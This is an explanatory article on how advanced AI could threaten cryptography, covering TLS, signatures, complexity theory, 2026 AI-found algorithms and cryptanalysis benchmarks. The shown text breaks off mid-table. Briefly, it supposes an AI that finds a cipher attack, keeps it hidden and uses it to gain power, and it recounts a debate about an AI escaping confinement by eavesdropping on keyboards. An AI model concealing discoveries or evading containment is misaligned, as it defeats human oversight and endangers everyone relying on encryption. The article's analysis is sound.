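# Threats from advanced AI to cryptographic systems and their place in catastrophe scenarios

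## How cryptography protects systems and how it can be broken

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. Web browsers, phones, payment cards and software updates all depend on it. Engineers build cryptographic systems from primitives, basic algorithms such as ciphers and signature schemes. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break a primitive faster than its designers intended. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI models began to contribute in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found both programmers' mistakes in widely used cryptographic code and weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. How much harm a discovery can do depends heavily on which part of a system it affects.

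### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server run a "handshake" before any account data crosses the network. The handshake is a short exchange of messages under a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) defines the current version.

The two computers need a shared secret key, but neither can send one to the other because anybody listening would get it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each side keeps one value private and shares another publicly. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Everyone knows a number g. The browser picks a secret number s and sends g^s. The server picks a secret number r and sends g^r. Each then raises the number it received to the power of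 its own secret number, and both get g^(rs).

For example, let g be 5, and after every calculation keep only the remainder on division by 23. If s is 6, the browser sends 8. If r is 15, the server sends 19. Both sides then compute the same key, 2. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 8 and 19, and needs to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. This takes a minute by hand when the divisor is 23, but no published method lets an ordinary computer do it with numbers of the size used in practice. Browsers mostly run the same procedure on elliptic curves, a different kind of arithmetic that gives equal security with much shorter numbers.

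The browser now shares a key with somebody, but that may not be the bank. An attacker in the middle could agree one key with the customer and another with the bank, then relay and read all their messages. Digital signatures prevent this, as Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains. A digital signature is a value that someone makes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The server sends a certificate, signed by a company called a certification authority, which states that a particular public key belongs to the bank's address. The server also uses the bank's private key to sign a record of the entire handshake. The attacker's handshake with the customer differs from the one the server signed, and the attacker can't sign a new record without the bank's private key, so the browser's check fails and the connection stops.

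After that, a symmetric cipher takes over, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). It uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, and it is fast enough for bulk traffic. In TLS 1.3, the cipher also attaches a check value to every chunk of data so that the receiving computer can detect tampering.

### Software updates and cryptocurrency

Digital signatures also protect software updates. When a phone maker issues an update, it signs the file with a private key, and every phone has the matching public key built in. The phone installs the file only if the public key verifies the signature, so it can safely receive copies over networks the maker does not control. But anyone who can forge the maker's signature can run their own code on every phone that accepts it.

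Cryptocurrencies depend even more on signatures, because anyone who can sign for coins can spend them. A Bitcoin payment is a message transferring certain coins to a new owner, signed with the private key that controls them. Computers across the network check the signature and add the payment to a shared ledger. A forged signature looks exactly like a real one, and Bitcoin has no institution that can reverse a fraudulent transfer, as a bank often can.

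### Hash functions and security levels

Signing a large file directly would be slow, so the signer first runs it through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short hash of fixed length, and then signs the hash. The draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the properties a hash function needs. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs with the same hash. If the second property fails, an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, get the signer to sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the harmful one.

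Cryptographers measure strength in bits. NIST's glossary entry for *security strength* defines a scheme as having N bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^N operations. For a good symmetric cipher, the best attack is close to brute force, which means trying every key. Adding one bit to the key doubles the search, because each old key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1. Ten bits allow 1,024 keys, and 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need roughly ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Conversely, a new attack that removes 20 bits of security reduces the number of operations needed by a factor of about a million.

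Key length and security level are not the same thing, though, and for public-key schemes they come far apart. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy while recovering them from the product is very hard, as Gongora, in *Digital security*, describes. Very hard still leaves a lot of room for cleverness. Known factoring methods do far better than trying every candidate, so a 2,048-bit RSA key gives only 112 bits of security. NIST publishes these equivalences, all of them for attackers with ordinary computers:

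| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | none currently approved | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more |

Every figure here is based on the best known attack. A better factoring method would lower every figure in the RSA column, even if the keys stayed the same.

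A system is also only about as strong as its weakest algorithm. In NIST's example, two parties establish a 256-bit AES key using a key-agreement method with 128 bits of security. The data gets only 128 bits of protection, since an attacker will target the key agreement instead of AES.

### Mathematics, implementation, keys and people

An attack on the mathematics uses a shortcut through the algorithm itself, like the better factoring method just mentioned. It threatens everyone who uses the algorithm, however carefully they use it. Issuing new keys of the same length does not help, because the same attack breaks them. Users have to switch to longer keys, if those would resist the attack, or to a different algorithm.

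An implementation flaw is an error in the software or hardware that applies a sound algorithm. For example, code may skip a step when it checks certificates, or it may take slightly longer on some keys than on others, so that an attacker who measures the delay can infer the key. TLS mostly leaves defenses against such leaks to implementers, according to Rescorla. Random number generators can also be faulty. If a generator can produce only 2^40 different keys, an attacker needs to try only those, even if the cipher uses 256-bit keys. An implementation flaw affects everyone who runs the faulty code. A patch usually fixes it, but any keys the flaw exposed also need to be replaced.

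The remaining route is to target the keys or the people who hold them instead of the cryptography. An attacker can copy a private key from a badly guarded server, bribe an employee, or persuade a certification authority to issue a certificate in the bank's name. According to NIST, security depends on the authority's trustworthiness and users' care with their keys, as well as the strength of the algorithms. A stolen key normally exposes only its owner, who can revoke it. Stealing a key from a certification authority or software vendor is more dangerous because many other people's computers trust that key.

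### Losing secrecy and losing authenticity

A thief who copies the bank's signing key still cannot read encrypted traffic recorded before the theft. The signing key never encrypted anything, and the browser and server created new secret numbers for each connection and deleted them afterwards. Rescorla's specification includes this property, called forward secrecy. It does not stop the thief from using the stolen key to pose as the bank in later connections.

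Now suppose that somebody breaks the mathematics of key agreement instead. The two public values, g^s and g^r, are in Thursday's recording. The attacker can use them to compute the session key and read everything, and can do the same with any recording from ten years earlier. This possibility is the reason for a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary records encrypted data today to read when an attack becomes available. No later upgrade can protect data that an adversary has already stored. Much of that data will have lost its value by then, but medical histories and diplomatic cables stay sensitive for a long time. Patton and Schwabe point out that today's traffic also carries passwords and database encryption keys. If nobody has changed them by the time an attacker reads the recording, the attacker can use them to get into current systems.

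An attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate websites, issue false updates and spend other people's coins from that day on, but cannot change what a phone installed last year. A forger could put an old date on a new contract, however, so old signed documents would lose some of their value as evidence. Cloudflare (2026) nonetheless calls data leaks severe but broken authentication catastrophic, because an active attacker needs only one overlooked key that a system still trusts. This ranking seems right for systems that act on what they receive, such as update mechanisms and remote logins, but it could easily be reversed for an archive of state secrets.

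### Quantum computers and post-quantum schemes

Much of this vocabulary developed around a different threat, quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines can. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently, and it defeats RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody is publicly known to have built a quantum computer large enough to run it against real keys. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable. A quantum search method, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps needed to break them in theory, but Cloudflare judges it impractical and sees no need to double key lengths. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable public-key schemes with ones that run on ordinary computers and that, as far as anyone knows, neither ordinary nor quantum computers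 can break. NIST opened a public competition for such schemes in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic symmetry.

The web has upgraded encryption before authentication because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, 73 percent of connections from people's browsers to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption by December 2026, but the certificates that prove a site's identity still relied on older methods. A sudden break of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography would therefore leave much new browser traffic secret but let attackers impersonate websites.

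### Theoretical breaks, practical breaks and secret ones

Cryptographers use "broken" in a weaker sense than the general public does. If a cipher is claimed to have 128-bit security, an attack that takes 2^120 steps is a theoretical break because it beats that claim, even though it needs far too much computation to run. An attack can also be impractical because of the data it needs. Anthropic describes attacks on a version of AES cut from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, which need the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. At 16 bytes a block, that is more than 10^32 bytes.

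Some attacks fall short of even a theoretical break. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky as saying that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the weakest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An attack that needs more operations than brute force does not lower the claimed security level, although it may lead to better attacks.

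A practical break is one that an attacker can run against the full scheme at the key sizes in use. In 2022, researchers found one against SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, and recovered its keys in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Because they published the attack while SIKE was still a candidate, the cryptographers running the competition could drop it.

Once a practical break is public, criminals can copy it, but defenders can start the slow work of replacing the algorithm. If the discoverer keeps it secret, nobody else has a reason to start. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) notes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries to themselves. How long a secret lasts also depends on how its holder uses it. A forged certificate or a false update leaves evidence, whereas decrypting a recording leaves none on the victim's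 side. Cloudflare reports that Google's Sophie Schmieg drew a comparison with the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, because an adversary with a fast enough quantum computer might only read messages to stay undetected.

Some discoveries are only partly disclosed. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that on December 3, 2026 the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but declined to give specifics. Outsiders then know that there is something to fix, but they cannot judge how practical the attack is or check whether a given system is exposed.

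Who knows about an undisclosed break also matters. An intelligence service that kept one secret could use it in a misuse scenario, a catastrophe in which people use AI to cause the harm. An AI system that found an attack and did not report it could use it in a takeover scenario, a catastrophe in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.

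## What theory says an attacker of any intelligence could break

No attacker can break a one-time pad that its users handle correctly, whatever the attacker's intelligence or computing power. The pad is a string of random letters or digits at least as long as the message. The sender and receiver each hold a copy, use it for a single message, and then destroy it.

Suppose an investor wants to send a broker the word SELL using the pad QXKD. The investor numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The result is IBVO. A spy who intercepts it can try all 456,976 four-letter pads. QXKD turns the text back into SELL, but BNKL turns it into HOLD, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one pad that produces it. Because the investor picked the pad at random, the intercepted text gives the spy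 no reason to prefer one message over another.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the general argument in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The textbook chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* reports that an internal memorandum on the subject had circulated among cleared researchers in 1945. A system has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted text leaves the odds of every possible message unchanged. Shannon showed that this requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Decrypting one encrypted text with every key gives one message per key, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some messages never appear and an eavesdropper can rule them out.

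The pad is hard to use correctly. If the investor uses the same pad twice, the spy can subtract one encrypted text from the other, which cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. That is often enough to work out both. The pad also doesn't prove who sent a message. A spy who guesses that IBVO means SELL can replace it with XLVG, and the broker will read HOLD. Above all, somebody has to deliver and guard all those random letters. In *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complains that one-time pads replace the easy problem of designing an algorithm with the much harder ones of key management and physical security.

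### Trying every key

Practical ciphers use a short key to protect a lot of data, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possible key. For a 128-bit key, one machine testing 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years, but a billion such machines working together would need only about 11,000. So the obstacle is partly how much hardware the attacker can build and power.

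Physics sets a minimum price for some of this work. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, gives the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that comes to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose that a search erases only one bit for every key it tries:

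- 2^128 erasures need at least 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours. That is a little under 1 percent of the electricity the world generates in a year.
- 2^256 erasures need at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would take about 3 × 10^22 years to emit that much energy.

The minimum energy for a 128-bit search is low enough that Landauer's principle alone does not rule out the search. A real search would use far more energy, since testing one AES key takes thousands of logical operations and ordinary chips use much more than the minimum energy for each. For a 256-bit search, no attacker could supply even the minimum.

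But the energy bound applies only to operations that discard information, such as overwriting a stored value. A reversible computer would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backward, and in theory its energy use has no such minimum. The Landauer figures are therefore not an absolute limit on every possible attacker, although nobody has built a reversible computer that could search keys on this scale.

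Physics still limits a computer's speed. Bremermann's limit, derived from Einstein's mass–energy equivalence and quantum uncertainty, is about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of computer. A computer with the mass of the Earth running at that rate is pure fantasy, but it would perform roughly 10^75 operations a second. It could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but doubling the key to 512 bits would extend the search to around 10^72 years. In what he admits is a rough estimate, Schneier says an extra key bit makes encryption less than 1 percent more complex while doubling the work of searching. Quantum computers change this less than one might expect, because Grover's algorithm effectively halves the key length and no quantum search that merely tests keys can do much better.

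All these limits apply to an attacker who treats the cipher as a black box. A clever attacker studies the cipher's internal design for a faster way to break it.

### P, NP and one-way functions

Computational complexity theory is the study of how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, and its central open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a cipher key is in NP because a computer that has a message and its encrypted form can check a proposed key by encrypting the message once and seeing whether the two encrypted forms match.

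If P equals NP, every solution that can be checked in polynomial time can also be found in polynomial time. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, lecture notes by Kabanets and Andrews (2011), applies this to cryptography. Given a function f that is easy to compute and a value y, one can check whether a guess x satisfies f(x) = y by computing f(x). If P equals NP, a computer can therefore find such an x in polynomial time, so any function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse.

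A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow, though. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sets aside whether an algorithm that takes n^100 steps would be feasible. With n = 128, that is 2^700 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but a proof would not make cryptography safe. It would show that every algorithm for certain problems is slow on some inputs, and those inputs could be rare. A cipher that resisted attack for only one key in a billion would be useless, even though its worst case was hard. As Impagliazzo points out, cryptographers need a way to generate problems that are almost all hard. Nobody has shown that such a method exists if P differs from NP. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) surveys what theorists do know. For example, they have found somewhat artificial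 NP problems such that if any one of them were easy on average, all of NP would be easy on average.

Cryptography needs more than problems that are hard on average, because the legitimate user has to know the answer. It needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs. The user picks a secret x, computes y = f(x), and publishes y. The user then already knows the solution to a problem that is hard for everyone else.

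Nobody has proved a public-key scheme secure without assumptions. Such a proof would imply that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. This theory concerns how work grows with key length, so it doesn't directly apply to AES-128, whose key length is fixed. But nobody knows how to prove that breaking AES-128 takes anything near 2^128 steps. The security proofs that cryptographers publish are conditional. They show that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem, and they assume that the problem is hard.

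### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's paper sorts the possible answers to these questions into five worlds. Nobody has proved which one is ours.

| World | What is true in it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | One-time pads and identification by physical means |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | The same |
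| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to generate, but not together with their answers | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a key in public | Also symmetric encryption, digital signatures and the hash functions they need |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a key in public | Also public-key encryption and almost any other cryptographic task |

To explain the differences, Impagliazzo imagines a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss with problems that Grouse can solve and Gauss can't. Gauss represents the attacker. In Algorithmica, Gauss can turn the method for checking an answer into a method for finding it. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to think up a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. This wouldn't help a bank, because attackers will spend more effort breaking in than customers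 spend logging in. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either, so they can't be used to tell a legitimate user from an impostor.

In Minicrypt, Grouse can finally stump Gauss by choosing x, computing f(x) and asking him to recover x. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favorite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and settle on a problem that they can answer and Gauss cannot. A browser and a bank do much the same when they agree on a key over an open network.

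Digital signatures survive in Minicrypt even though they use a public key, because they don't require two strangers to share a secret and can be built from a one-way function alone. In the simplest design, the signer generates two random secrets for each bit of a message, one for 0 and one for 1, then applies the one-way function to every secret and publishes the results. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit. Anyone can apply the function to these secrets and compare the results with the published values, but a forger would have to reverse the function to find the unrevealed secrets. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, though longer constructions remove this limit.

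AI Frontiers concludes that in Minicrypt people could still sign software updates and use cryptocurrencies. This is possible, but most systems today sign with RSA or elliptic curves, and they would have to move to signatures built from hash functions before anyone exploited the break in those schemes.

Secret communication would change more. Without public-key encryption, two people would have to exchange a key in person or get one from a service they both trust, which would make surveillance easier. Schneier notes that the login system Kerberos and the GSM standard for mobile phones already use such a service. To avoid relying on one service, he suggests that users could get a piece of each key from five different servers.

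Impagliazzo assumes that the inhabitants of his five worlds know about every algorithm that exists there. In reality, people could be living in Minicrypt, or somewhere worse, while believing that they live in Cryptomania. AI can't change which world we live in, but it could discover an algorithm that reveals which one it is. According to AI Frontiers, cryptographers and complexity theorists broadly agree that we probably live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In 1995, Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania the closest to the real world, yet called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

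### Why public-key schemes look more exposed

Two strangers can agree on a key by the Diffie–Hellman method because raising g to the power s and then r gives the same result as raising it to r and then s. Very few operations have this property and are also hard to reverse. They all come from algebra with a good deal of regular structure, which an attacker can also use. In SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that was broken in 2022, each side had to publish the positions of some extra points on a curve so that both could arrive at the same key, and the attack used those points.

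A scheme's age is only moderate evidence that it is secure. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026, after nearly 50 years of scrutiny, researchers published an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme. The attack appeared to reduce the computation needed to break McEliece below NIST's security thresholds. Designers chose structured lattices because the extra symmetry makes schemes faster, and Anthropic's quantum attack applies to lattices of this kind.

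A symmetric cipher only has to scramble data so that unscrambling it requires the key, and there are many ways to do that. If one pattern of mixing turns out to be weak, designers can add more rounds or choose another pattern. Schneier imagines aliens who know far more mathematics than humans do. They might well defeat public-key cryptography, which is based on number theory, but Schneier describes symmetric cryptography as "so much nonlinear muddle" and finds its complete collapse unimaginable. For people who are still worried, Schneier proposes a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds of scrambling, compared with ten rounds in AES-128.

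Confidence in symmetric ciphers rests on experience, not on a proof. If P equals NP and the algorithm is fast in practice, an attacker could break these ciphers too. Cryptanalysts have already broken some symmetric designs and hash functions. But a symmetric cipher doesn't depend on one mathematical problem that a single discovery could make easy, whereas one fast factoring algorithm would defeat RSA everywhere.

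### Does hardness limit any AI?

Some people go further and argue that complexity theory protects cryptography from AI however capable it becomes. Keith Adams, who worked on starting Facebook's AI research laboratory, makes the case in an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about what an intelligent system can do. "Hardness" does have one.
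2. Complexity theory classifies a problem by every possible way of solving it, on any computer that works on known principles. A hard problem is therefore hard for every solver, human or artificial.
3. Many useful problems are hard. Adams's examples are finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, satisfying a logical formula, and packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. All three are NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP.
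4. A sound cryptosystem forces anyone without the key to solve a hard problem.
5. So AI will not make cryptography obsolete, and people who want to confine an AI should build the barriers out of hard problems.

If a problem is hard, it is hard for every solver, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do anything. But nobody has proved the problems hard. Adams concedes this about P and NP but treats it as a minor gap, on the grounds that all serious researchers believe the two differ. For factoring and discrete logarithms (the problem behind Diffie–Hellman), Impagliazzo wrote that confidence rests on "our ignorance of any good method" after decades of research. That ignorance is decent evidence about what human mathematicians will find next year, but much weaker evidence about what a far better mathematician could find, a case that Adams's conclusion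 also covers.

NP-completeness is also about worst cases. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key scheme based on a relative of Adams's packing problem. The recipient began with an easy list of weights, in which each weight was larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, and disguised it with modular multiplication. The published list looked like any other. By 1982 Adi Shamir had found a way to undo the disguise in polynomial time. The general packing problem remained NP-complete, but the scheme used only easy special cases of it.

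The public-key schemes in use do not rest on NP-complete problems. Factoring can be posed as the question of whether a number has a factor between 2 and k, and a list of the number's prime factors quickly proves either answer. If any NP-complete problem had short proofs for both answers, then every problem in NP would, and most theorists doubt that. So factoring is probably easier than the NP-complete problems. Theorists have similar evidence about the approximate lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. RSA could therefore fall to an ordinary computer even if P differs from NP. Shor's algorithm factors numbers efficiently on a quantum computer, but nobody knows a comparable algorithm for NP-complete problems.

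Lattice cryptographers have a better argument than Adams's. In Doge Protocol's *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), a long-running thread on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, the cryptographer Daniel Apon contrasts lattice problems with finding the shortest tour of London's pubs. The shortest-route problem is NP-complete, but the pub tour is easy in practice because nobody arranged the pubs to make it hard, whereas cryptographers design their problems to be hard. ML-KEM rests on a version of the Learning With Errors problem, where an attacker must recover secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small error. Theorists have proved that solving random instances of Learning With Errors is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of certain lattice problems.

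This deals with the gap between worst and average cases, but it still relies on the assumption that the worst cases are hard. Cryptographers also base key sizes on the best known attacks, not on the proof. In the same thread, Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare admits that cryptographers have in the past misjudged the effort an attack needs because they did not know certain tricks. Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust expected AI to speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice algorithms but not to invalidate existing security proofs. He may well be right that the proofs would remain correct, but after the discovery of a fast lattice algorithm they would no longer give any assurance of security.

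An attacker may not have to solve the hard problem. The writer Gwern Branwen debated this in 2016 with an online commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who studied complexity theory. The commenter held that people could keep secrets even from a superintelligence by connecting two simple devices that ran only a text editor and RSA. Branwen replied that an AI that could not break AES might still send a drone to pick up the sounds or radio signals of a keyboard. The commenter answered that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people then know what to defend. Both points are sound, but RSA was an odd choice for the device. AES with keys exchanged by hand would have relied on much safer assumptions, and a one-time pad would have required no assumptions about the attacker's computing power.

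### Two trusted hypotheses that fell in 2026

The events of October 2026 bear on how strongly a long record of failed attempts suggests that a problem is hard. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n^3 steps. For decades researchers found only slight speedups that left the exponents at 2 and 3. They came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent, and they built a large body of theory on that assumption. As late as February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier".

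Eight months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved both hypotheses false. It lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams also co-authored the February paper.

Anthropic's Claude found the underlying algorithm. An employee had given an internal model some open problems in the theory of cryptography, including the task of verifying and improving experimental schemes based on a problem called Zero-k-Clique. Claude instead produced an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind the schemes, after writing 16 million tokens (units of text, typically a few letters long) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and Claude checked the main theorems with the proof assistant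 Lean.

Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices (grids of numbers). Fast methods for multiplying matrices break the job into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm does the same but skips every piece that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. It builds on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both experts, had tried similar approaches with other identities but failed to find the shortcut.

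Yet the practical effect is close to zero. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 percent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and halving the work would require a list of about 2^1250 entries. The constant factors, which the paper calls "enormous", reduce the benefit further. No cipher in common use relies on either hypothesis. If an attack on a 128-bit scheme lowered its exponent in the same proportion as the 3SUM result, the scheme would still have 127.95 bits of security.

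The two hypotheses had also shown some signs of weakness. Theorists already knew, for example, that a procedure could solve 3SUM with only slightly more than n comparisons, not counting the work of choosing which comparisons to make. Nobody knows a similar result for the satisfiability problem. The hypothesis that satisfiability needs exponential time in general survived, as did the hypothesis for versions of 3SUM with four or more numbers, so we shouldn't lose confidence in every hardness assumption equally. But improvements have ranged from a reduction of 0.0008 in the 3SUM exponent to a single attack that made SIKE useless, and complexity theory gives no way to tell in advance how large the next one will be.

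## Tests of how well AI models break ciphers

Researchers also test directly what AI systems can break. Before language models were good enough to test, researchers trained neural networks that each did one narrow task.

### Neural networks before language models

In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to attack Speck-32/64, a small cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. He built on differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. After a few rounds, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the network learned to distinguish these encrypted pairs from random data. An attacker can then guess the last round's key, undo that round, and check whether the network classifies the result as an encrypted pair. Each extra round makes the pattern fainter, and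 Gohr's key recovery reached only 11 rounds.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) also describes a 2022 attempt by Emily Wenger and colleagues to solve Learning With Errors, the lattice problem behind ML-KEM. Wenger's team trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many noisy equations that shared one secret. To predict the results of the equations, the network had to pick up information about the secret, which the researchers extracted by feeding it chosen inputs. This worked for small problems in which most of the secret numbers were zero, whereas ML-KEM hides at least 512 numbers, most of which are not zero.

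### Early tests of language models

Maskey and colleagues encrypted 501 short texts in nine ways and tested whether language models could decrypt them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, exactly restored 98 percent of the texts in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter three places along the alphabet. It restored 1 percent of those in the Vigenère cipher, which cryptanalysts learned to break in the 19th century, and none of those encrypted with AES or RSA.

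The AES score means little, because nobody can read AES-encrypted text without the key. The RSA score is more surprising, because the test used the modulus 3,233 (53 × 61), which takes a few minutes to factor by hand. But the models had to answer within 1,536 tokens, so the test mostly measured what they could do without much working. Results like these soon became outdated. TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* reports that in 2026 an engineer using GPT-6 Astra took six hours to decrypt an 1809 letter about French troop positions.

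Some other benchmarks use puzzles with a planted weakness for the model to find. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can describe a scheme in the formal languages that security-checking software can read. The best of nine models scored 48.7 out of 100, but that model was again from the Claude 3.5 generation, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

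### CryptanalysisBench

In July 2026 a group from several universities and Anthropic published a much harder test. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, collected 191 tasks, each built around one real scheme. The schemes fall into six families:

- block ciphers
- hash functions
- digital signatures
- public-key encryption
- key encapsulation, a public-key method for sending a fresh session key
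- authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also detects tampering

All but eight of the schemes come from four NIST competitions, and nearly all of those are losing entries. The designers believed the schemes were secure, so the flaws are unintentional, and experts missed some of them for years.

Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with published practical breaks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes with no published attack fast enough to use in the test. Seven widely studied ciphers in Tier 2, including AES, also form a "challenge set". The model must attack a version of each with the largest number of rounds that anyone has attacked even in theory, such as seven of the ten rounds of AES.

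Most full-strength Tier 2 schemes are probably out of reach, so models also try easy, medium and hard versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds. Choosing these versions is difficult because a small change can greatly increase security. The best attack takes about 2^16 steps on five-round AES, 2^40 on six rounds and about 2^100 on seven. For most schemes, Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose settings meant to require 2^30 to 2^40 steps to break the easy version and 2^60 to 2^80 to break the hard one. The attack program had eight processor cores and two hours, enough for roughly 2^46 simple operations, so breaking a hard version requires either a better attack than expected or a mistake in the settings.

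### How a security game works

Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secret. In CryptanalysisBench, a game goes like this:

1. The model reads the scheme's source code and chooses a game, such as recovering the key or forging a message.
2. A separate program, the controller, generates a fresh secret. It runs in its own isolated environment, so the model cannot simply read the secret from memory.
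3. The model sends the queries that the rules permit. In one game it may ask the controller to decrypt anything except the one encrypted message it has to crack.
4. The model submits an answer, and the controller checks it.
5. After up to two hours of practice, the model hands in a script that must carry out the whole attack unaided. The verifier runs the script against new secrets.

A program can check a recovered key or a forged message. In other games, the model must decide which of two messages the controller encrypted. A guess is right half the time, so the script has to win at least 17 games out of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts. Because nobody has to judge whether an argument sounds convincing, the scores are unusually trustworthy for a test of research skill.

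### Results for five models

Each model had two attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. The last column shows how many Tier 2 schemes each model broke in at least one version, reduced or full.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 24 |
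| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 37 |
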